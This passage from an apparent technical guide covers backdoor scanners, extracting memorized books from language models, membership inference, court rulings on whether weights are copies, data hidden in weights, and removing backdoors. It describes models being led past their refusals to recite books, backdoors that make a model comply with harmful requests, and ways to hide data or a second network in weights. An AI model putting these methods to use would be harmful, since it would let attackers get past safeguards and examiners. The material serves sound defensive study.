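Only about one in 1,000 flagged models would actually have a backdoor, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of all models correctly. If the site deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 10,000 harmless ones, and there would still be about a 40% chance that the scanner had missed at least one backdoored model.

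If other evidence had put the chance of a backdoor in a particular model at 10%, the same alarm would raise it to about 91%.

A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and keep 9 of the true finds. Two scanners that both look for memorized text would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining methods that work differently, such as Microsoft's scanner and activation matching, would be better. The second scanner could be slow and expensive, because it would examine only the 10,000 models the first one flagged instead of a million.

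For a single scan to raise only about ten false alarms, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than one clean model in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 clean models without a false alarm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13. The figure of 10 backdoored models in a million is also an assumption, because Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face counted malicious templates and hidden programs, and no comparable count exists for backdoors in the weights.

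For now, an alarm is best treated as a reason to investigate. If the scanner has proposed a trigger, the examiner can add it to fresh prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with those of its parent and several unrelated models. A string that repeatedly makes only the suspect model write insecure code is far stronger evidence of a backdoor than the scanner's score.

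## Finding whether a given text or personal record is in the weights

When a novelist complains that a language model "has my book in it", she could mean any of three things:

- The developer trained the model on her book.
- The model can reproduce passages from it.
- The weights contain a copy of it.

A model may have trained on a novel, be able to recite it, or contain a copy of it in its weights, and people often treat proof of one of these as proof of another. A model loses the exact wording of most of what it trains on, so finding the novel on a list of training data doesn't show that the model can recite a line of it. If the model recites a long passage, it almost certainly trained on that passage, but the passage may have come from a review or a fan site. Whether the weights contain a copy is partly a legal question. Researchers say that a model has memorized a text when its weights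 encode the text in some form, and courts disagree about whether such an encoding is a copy.

### The extraction test

An examiner who has the weights doesn't need to wait for the model to recite anything, because the token probabilities show how likely it is to do so. The standard test works like this:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from the text.
2. Give the model the first 50, called the prefix.
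3. Read off the probability of each of the next 50 true tokens, given everything before it.
4. Multiply the 50 probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities the model gives each correct token yields the chance that it would write the whole continuation word for word. For a 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.98 per token, the chance is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the model would produce the passage roughly once in three tries. With a probability of 0.5 per token, which would be very good for an unfamiliar novel, the chance is 0.5^50, or about 9 × 10^-16, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

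Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if this chance is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check that the threshold was strict enough, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a chance below one in 10^15, or roughly 50% per token, as in the second example above.

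They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The test found four small extractable areas, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Both are widely available online, so Phi 4 could have memorized them from sources other than Coates's book. An examiner should search for other sources of any passage the model reproduces, and set aside anything the prefix makes easy to guess, such as a list of months or a standard license.

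Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, are more skeptical about extraction as evidence, because a model that can do arithmetic may correctly complete a sum it has never seen. They trained small models on increasing amounts of carefully deduplicated web text. Eventually the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they hadn't seen. But these passages were only 64 tokens long, including the prefix, and web pages contain many stock phrases. The result doesn't undermine a 50-token match from the middle of a novel, but it shows why an extraction rate needs to be compared with the rate on unseen text.

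A personal record such as a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but it can still be good evidence if it is hard to guess. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) measures this kind of memorization by ranking the true value among other possible values. For a phone number, the examiner could put the real number and 9,999 random ones into the same sentence and check which one the model gives the highest probability. A model that wasn't trained on the real number would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking it first. The random numbers should share the real number's area code, because the model could predict that from the person's city. Ranking first doesn't show which document the number came from.

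### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied the extraction test to 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They chose half the books at random and the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They started a new test every 10 characters, about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated how much of each book fell within at least one extractable passage.

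| Book | Model | Share of book in extractable passages |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen2.5 72B | 5.8% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | 3.9% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% |

Most of the books were below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from that model. An average like this is almost useless for judging a particular book, so an author who wants to show that a model memorized her book has to test that model for that book. When the researchers raised the threshold to a 1% chance per passage, they could still extract 91% of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in one of the suits against Meta.

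A score of 96% also doesn't mean that a reader could extract the book from the model. The test supplies 50 true tokens each time, so anyone using it to recover a book would already need at least half of the text. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D" and feeding the model's own output back to it. They obtained nearly all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. They describe this book as an extreme case.

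### Books in commercial chatbots

An examiner who has only an API usually can't see the probabilities, so they have to get the model to write out the text. Developers also train chatbots to refuse such requests and may filter the answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

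The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest match (words) | Had to get around a refusal? | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of how much the models memorized. They tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing more than 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, and the results may not apply to the newer ones.

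A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* even though it wrote pages that followed the plot and used the right character names. A model can learn a plot from summaries and reviews, so such pages don't prove that it contains the book, though an author might easily think they do.

As a control, the researchers used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue its opening. None could continue the opening of *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 romance that is in Books3 and that the developers may well have trained on. Failure at this first step therefore can't distinguish a book that a model wasn't trained on from one that it was trained on but didn't memorize or won't reproduce.

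### Matches that are too short

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) appears to show memorization on a much larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some authors' books, then asked the models to write out passages of 81 other books from plot summaries. They report that the models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of a book.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls this measurement invalid, for reasons that also apply to many amateur tests. The measurement counts any run of five or more words that also appears somewhere in the book, while researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools the matches from 100 answers to each summary. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, it reports coverage of 20% to 51%, although no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive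 words of the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

The prompts could also give away the answers. Suppose a book contains "Maria left her keys on the piano" and the summary in the prompt mentions that Maria forgot her keys, which were on a piano. A competent model could write the original sentence without having seen the book. The researchers removed phrases of five or more words that appeared in both the prompt and the answer, but that wouldn't catch this example.

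Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how many matches arise this way. The researchers didn't do that, but as a control they fine-tuned the models on made-up stories instead of real books. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they treated as nearly zero. If that is right, a similar score can't mean that a model memorized a fifth of a book.

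Cooper helped write both of the book studies described above, so has an interest in their methods, but the criticism of the coverage figures is convincing. It doesn't apply to the study's longest matches, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction and which include one of about 460 words. The dispute matters outside research because people planning copyright suits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tries to set out what counts as valid evidence of extraction, partly to help courts assess expert testimony.

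### Membership inference

A model may have trained on a text that it can't reproduce. Membership inference is used to look for weaker signs of that training. In the simplest version, the examiner measures the model's error in predicting the text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the error is below a cutoff.

This test can work well on small training sets. Morris and colleagues found cases where it scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, even though they couldn't extract any of the training passages. But the score falls as the training set grows. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was about 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million. The researchers predict that the test will fail on an average passage for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version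 of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Passages that occur many times in the training data should be easier to detect than the average.

Some early benchmarks made membership inference look better than this. Their designers often took the "members" from text written before a model's training ended and the "non-members" from text written afterwards, so the two groups differed in ways unrelated to the model. If only the later texts mention a 2024 election, a program can separate the groups by searching for the year 2024, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that, on the benchmarks they examined, simple methods like this did better than the published attacks. A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source and period.

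Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024 to test a whole collection of texts at once, which can reveal a difference too small to see in any one of them. Suppose a model's average error is 3.19 on a newspaper's published articles and 3.20 on comparable articles it can't have seen, and that the error typically varies by 0.5 from article to article. With 100 articles in each group, the difference of 0.01 between the averages is far smaller than the random variation of about 0.07. With 100,000 in each group, the random variation falls to about 0.002, and a difference of 0.01 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

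Comparable articles are hard to find. The newspaper might have unpublished drafts from the same years, but drafts tend to be rougher, and rougher text may be harder for a model to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test needs no comparable articles, but it works only when the examiner knows the order of the training data. A positive result for a collection shows only that some of its texts were probably in the training data, not which ones.

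### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize in total. To make sure that the models couldn't work anything out from general patterns, they trained them on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and the whole sequence 704. The amount memorized is the number of bits that the trained model saves:

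bits memorized = bits in the sequence − bits needed to write it down with the model's help

If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding the text with the model takes only 2 bits per token, or 128 in all, so the model has memorized 576 of the 704 bits. The researchers added up these savings over larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

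At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorize about 3.6 GB. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can contain only a tiny part of its training text word for word.

The estimate can't rule out a particular book, because memorizing one takes so little of the model's capacity. A novel the length of the first *Harry Potter* has about 100,000 tokens. If a good model needs 3 bits per token to encode ordinary English prose, memorizing the novel takes about 300,000 bits. That is the capacity of about 83,000 parameters, or about 0.001% of the 8-billion-parameter model.

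The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also depends on how researchers measure it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and got about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train without changing the original model. Training doesn't always find the best way to store data, so all these experiments may underestimate what is possible. The only strict limit is the size of the file. A 20 MB adapter can't hold 1 GB of someone's letters unless the letters compress extremely well or the original model already contains them.

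### When extraction fails

Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Someone who ran only the first test would have missed most of what the model had memorized. They could not extract some passages with any prefix they tried, and the test can't show whether the model had memorized those.

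Refusals can also hide text that a chatbot has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped reciting *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues then started from the beginning of each chapter and noticed that the model sometimes agreed to a request it had refused earlier. Fine-tuning can remove such refusals. Cooper describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted parts of *New York Times* articles that it had memorized in earlier training.

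The same problem arises when a developer claims to have removed a text. Retraining a large model from scratch without the text is extremely expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, that adjust the existing weights until the model no longer produces it. But a model that has only been trained not to output the information can pass the same tests as one that has lost it.

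Rounding a model's weights can bring back text that unlearning seemed to remove. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.27, and someone then quantizes the model so that weights can only be multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that quantizing models after unlearning restored much of the supposedly forgotten material.

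An examiner who wants to check a claim of unlearning should therefore do more than repeat the developer's test:

- Try longer prefixes and start from many places in the text.
- Let the model write freely, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does to recover poisoned examples.
- Quantize the model and test it again.
- Fine-tune it on half of the text and see whether it can then recite the other half.

The last test needs a control model that wasn't previously trained on the text, since fine-tuning on half a book also teaches the style and vocabulary of the rest. If the suspect model reproduces long passages and the control doesn't, the text was still in the weights. If neither model reproduces anything, the examiner can report which methods failed and how much effort went into them. A complete, verified training record that doesn't include the text would be better evidence of absence, though the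 examiner would also have to search that record for quotations and other copies.

### Whether memorized text is a copy in law

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions like "What are the lyrics?" Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the models store statistical patterns instead of texts, and that GEMA should have to point to the parts of the model that contain the lyrics. The court held that a text can be fixed in probability values as well as in any other form, and that getting recognizable lyrics out of the model was enough to prove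 it contained them.

The court held that the European copyright exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI has appealed. It said the ruling misunderstands how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

The High Court in London had reached a very different conclusion one week earlier. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* quotes the judge's finding that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that, under the British law at issue, an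 infringing copy must have contained the work at some point. The judge found that the weights had never contained Getty's works.

The two courts had different evidence. In Munich, the judges could compare the lyrics with ChatGPT's output. In London, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty had dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts, and its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. The judge therefore had to decide whether the model itself was a copy, but not whether its output contained copies. Getty was due to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Neither this appeal nor OpenAI's seems to have produced a ruling by December.

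The Munich court has since gone further in a second case brought by GEMA, ordering the AI music company Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 31 July 2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which can hold a recognizable copy even though compression discards some of the original (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The comparison suits a song that a model can reproduce almost perfectly, but not the great majority of training texts, which no one has managed to extract. The European Union's highest court may soon say more about liability for what chatbots write. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), but liability for outputs wouldn't settle whether the weights are a copy.

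American courts have so far focused more on whether training is fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that the first two decisions found that training can be fair use, and that the plaintiffs in both cases had no convincing evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

Data protection authorities have a similar disagreement about personal records. In July 2024, the Hamburg authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns it into mathematical relationships. On this view, people can demand correction or deletion of a service's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically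 anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, the model must be very unlikely to reveal the personal data it trained on, through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, taking into account all the means someone might reasonably use.

Technical evidence matters much more under the Board's test than under Hamburg's approach. If a developer shows that its chatbot refuses to give out home addresses, that is some evidence of how it responds to ordinary questions. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to consider people who run the model without its chat template, examine its probabilities or fine-tune it to remove the refusals.

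## Hidden content that inspection cannot rule out

A weight file can also hold content that has no effect on the model's answers. People have long hidden messages in the pixels of photographs, and a model's weights have far more room. Hiding one bit in each weight of a model with 7 billion weights would store 875 MB.

### Data in the low-order bits

A 32-bit weight has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its approximate size and 23 for the fraction. Changing the last bit of a weight of 0.3 changes its value by about 0.00000003, too little to matter. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites tests on older models in which researchers could overwrite between 19 and 27 of each weight's 32 bits without making the model noticeably worse. Large language models now usually have 16 bits per weight or fewer, which leaves less room for hidden data, but one bit per weight in a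 model with 7 billion weights still adds up to 875 MB.

The order of the neurons can hold data too, since reordering them doesn't change what a network computes. A layer of 4,096 neurons has enough possible orders to encode about 5 kB.

Data hidden in a model's weights do nothing until another program extracts and reassembles them. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that real attacks have so far usually put their payload in code or data outside the weights. For someone who just wants to run a model safely, the code is therefore a bigger concern than hidden data. Hidden data matter more to a company that suspects an employee of smuggling out secrets in a model the company is about to publish.

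If the examiner has a trusted original and the suspect file is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes shows whether the file has been altered. Checking a supposed fine-tune is harder because fine-tuning changes the low-order bits of almost every weight. The examiner would need the fine-tuned model from before anyone hid data in it, and perhaps only the person who hid the data has that.

Without an original to compare against, the examiner can look for patterns in the bits. The first bit of every byte in plain English text is normally 0, so unencrypted text would be easy to spot. Encryption removes this pattern, and each bit of well-encrypted data is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The lowest bits of trained weights look much the same, because they record tiny differences left over from billions of adjustments. If encrypted data and ordinary weights both produce ones about half the time,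 finding that proportion has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help the examiner tell them apart.

*Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2023) tested three ways of detecting data hidden in the low-order bits of a model's weights. It reports almost perfect accuracy when the data occupied the more significant of those bits, but poor detection when they occupied only the least significant ones. Hidden data stand out more in the higher bits because those bits are less random. A clean result therefore mainly rules out a sender who was careless or tried to hide too much data.

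Some files are easier to check because their low-order bits should follow a strict pattern, and any deviation would need an explanation. When someone converts 16-bit weights to 32 bits in the usual way, the extra bits are all zeros. The version of Kimi K2.7 Code that its uploader expanded from 4 to 16 bits should have at most 16 different values in each block of weights that shared a scale.

### A second network in the same weights

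Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, showed that one set of weights can serve as two networks without making the file any bigger. In their normal order, the weights form a public network, called the carrier. Reordered with a secret key, the same weights form a second network that does a different job.

The researchers tried this with ResNet50, an image-recognition network with about 26 million weights. In one case, the public network classified 94.3% of images correctly in a test with 10 categories, and the hidden one got 75.2% in a harder test with 100 categories. Networks trained separately for each task scored 94.5% and 75.1%, so sharing the weights barely affected accuracy. The experiments don't show how large a second network someone could hide in a modern language model.

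Guo and colleagues assume that the examiner has the weights and knows the hiding method and even the secret task. Without the key, the examiner can still test different orders of the weights, but a single layer with 36,864 weights has about 10^152,336 possible orders, so trying them at random is hopeless. The researchers prove that deciding whether a suitable order exists is NP-complete in general, which means that no known efficient method works in every case, though some cases could still be easy. The key can also be a memorable password, in which case the examiner could try a list of common ones.

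An examiner might also notice extra normalization values in the file, because the most accurate version stores a separate set for each hidden network. But the researchers got good results with another type of normalization that doesn't need the extra sets.

Finding an order of the weights that works doesn't prove that someone hid a network in them. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on the 100-category images and rearranged its weights to resemble a network trained on the 10-category ones. The rearranged network scored 90.6%, although nobody had hidden anything in it. A deliberately hidden network scored about 93%, so it would be hard to set a threshold that separates the two.

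This works because an order of that length contains so much information that someone who chooses it after seeing the weights can put most of the second network into the order. A short password can't contain a network, so if a particular short password produces a score of 93% and a random one does no better than guessing, the second network was in the file.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

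A backdoor changes what a model does, but testing may not reveal it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve loans. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that can turn any application into an approved one with a very small change, such as a slightly different loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, can distinguish the dishonest trainer's models from honestly trained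 ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. If an efficient test raised an alarm on 5% of honest models, it would also do so on almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so the alarm would be worthless as evidence.

The results depend on what the examiner can see:

| Examiner's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse) |
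| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A problem called sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard |

The result in the first row applies very widely, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from an examiner who reads the weights. The examiner might see that something is wrong, but still couldn't find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The other two results are much stronger, because even an examiner who can inspect everything can't detect the backdoor. But they cover only simple networks whose first layer is random and never trained.

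The 2022 theorems don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in the weights of a large language model such as Kimi K2.7 Code from every efficient examiner. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs for examiners with access to the weights need a known random distribution for comparison, and no one has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights.

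Later work has extended the theory. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that backdoors in networks with many layers can be undetectable even to an examiner with unlimited computing power. It also describes a 2024 result that covers some language models and relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for rewriting programs to hide how they work. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls that technique impractical, so the 2024 result is better evidence that such backdoors are possible in principle than that an examiner will encounter one on Hugging Face.

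*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes another way to backdoor language models. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. Someone with the weights can see all the numbers but may have no efficient way to work out what triggers the backdoor.

Kaneko also proves that an attacker who can affect training only by labeling examples as triggered or not can't install a trigger rule that is easy to teach the model but impossible for the examiner to reconstruct. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. An examiner with an equal number of labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

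Kaneko tested two secret rules, one easy to learn and one hard, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the easy rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs 86% to 94% of the time, and the examiner's models did so 85% to 93% of the time. With the hard rule, both sets of models were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

The labeled examples are hard to get in practice, because an examiner who has never seen the backdoor fire has no triggers to learn from. Kaneko tried generating examples with an automated search, which worked for rules that required up to about eight phrases to appear together, but most runs failed with ten. The search also used the exact text the backdoor would make the model produce, which an examiner usually wouldn't know.

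### Why testing every input fails

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code's, allows 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts per second, would need about 3 × 10^74 years to try them all. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

Random testing can still put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answers, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 prompts in a million would produce one. But out of 10^100 possible prompts, 3 in a million is 3 × 10^94. If the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens, only about 1 in 6 × 10^23 random prompts contains it, but the attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

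A mathematical proof could in principle cover all these prompts without testing each one, but Goldwasser and colleagues' results are an obstacle to this too. If their assumptions hold, no efficient method can tell the clean models in their theorems from the backdoored ones, so none can certify the clean models and reject the backdoored ones.

People sometimes argue more broadly that no one can decide whether a neural network ever does something harmful. This may seem to follow from the fact that no general method can decide it for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do.

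These theorems don't directly apply to language models, because they are about programs that can use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights, a fixed number format and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, someone could answer the question by running the model on every input and recording the results, but this would take 3 × 10^74 years. A search for Guo and colleagues' hidden networks would also finish eventually, because the number of possible orders is finite.

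Even for ordinary programs, undecidability only rules out a single method that works on all of them, and programmers do prove things about particular programs. Undecidability theorems become more relevant when a model controls tools and can keep writing to outside storage, because the examiner is then asking about a larger program that includes the network.

### Destroying stored data

An examiner who can't tell whether a file holds hidden data can often destroy any that is there. The simplest way is to overwrite the bits that might hold it. If the new bits don't depend on the old ones, nobody can recover the hidden data from them, however well the sender encrypted it or protected it against errors.

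In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid real malware in four older text and image models and compared several methods on them. They measured what share of the malware's bits someone could still read correctly afterwards. Because each bit is 0 or 1, random guessing gets 50% right.

| Method | Hidden bits still correct, on average |
|---|---|
| Overwriting 19 low-order bits with GrayShield's varying pattern | about 50% |
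| Overwriting them with one fixed pattern | 50% |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | about 50% |
| Adding random noise | about 69% |

The first method reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point and needed no training data. Adding noise was unreliable, and the result varied greatly with the noise's strength. If 69% of the bits survive, a sender who stored many copies of each bit can usually recover it by majority vote. Fine-tuning the model on 256 clean examples also left more of the data readable than would be expected by chance.

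Overwriting bits protects only against data hidden in those bits. Foundjem and colleagues, for example, did not overwrite the embedding layers or the final classifier. Their models had 32-bit weights with 23 fraction bits each. A common 16-bit format has only 7, so an examiner can overwrite fewer bits per weight before the model gets worse.

Data stored elsewhere in the weights can survive overwriting of the low-order bits. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) reports that hidden medical images remained recognizable after fine-tuning, pruning and rounding to 4 bits. Data stored in the order of the neurons would also survive any change to the low-order bits, but *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* found that randomly reordering the weight matrices neutralizes it. Reordering the neurons should also disrupt a hidden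 network like Guo and colleagues', because the key would then pick out the wrong weights. Combining reordering with overwriting therefore makes sense.

### Removing a behaviour without finding it

A hidden behaviour is harder to destroy than stored data because it may depend on the same weights as the model's useful abilities. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors that Anthropic had deliberately put in its "sleeper agent" models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. Further training therefore isn't guaranteed to remove a hidden behaviour, though an examiner might be suspicious of a network that training doesn't change.

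In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) propose planting a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same effect as the suspected one but a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. The paper's measurements suggest that backdoors with the same effect change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known one can weaken the unknown one too. In the main experiments, the defender used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it.

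The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a certain sentence structure. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse when the trigger was present. The last column gives the range of its general helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10. CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods.

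| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

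Rounding hardly affected these backdoors, although it destroys data in the low-order bits well. The dummy backdoor removed them far better than the other methods did, without making the model less helpful. But the defender has to know what the hidden behaviour is. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users, it didn't reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. They also didn't test backdoors designed to resist this method.

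Merging the suspect with a clean copy can also weaken a backdoor, because averaging the weights roughly halves the changes that the backdoor depends on. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a clean model on less than 10% of the original training examples, merge it with the suspect and add harmless background information to each prompt. They report that, in the best case, this reduced the success of advanced attacks by 98%, with little effect on normal performance. The defender needs some trustworthy training data. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender supplied the pre-trained model, so a backdoor already in it could end up in both of the merged models.

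A defender can also leave the model unchanged and add noise to its inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so that a small secret change to the input no longer has much effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the backdoor needs. An attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

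All the success rates above come from researchers who planted the backdoors and could test whether the triggers still worked. An examiner who hasn't found a trigger can't run that test. They can say that a treatment removed 95% of similar backdoors in experiments, but not whether it worked on the model being examined.

### Controlling the build

An examiner has less to infer from the finished file if someone they trust controlled how it was made. Exact replay, described earlier for OPEN-1B, is especially useful against data stored in the weights. If training starts from agreed random numbers and every step reproduces the published hash, the data and program determine every bit of the weights, so nobody could have overwritten the low-order bits afterwards without changing the final hash.

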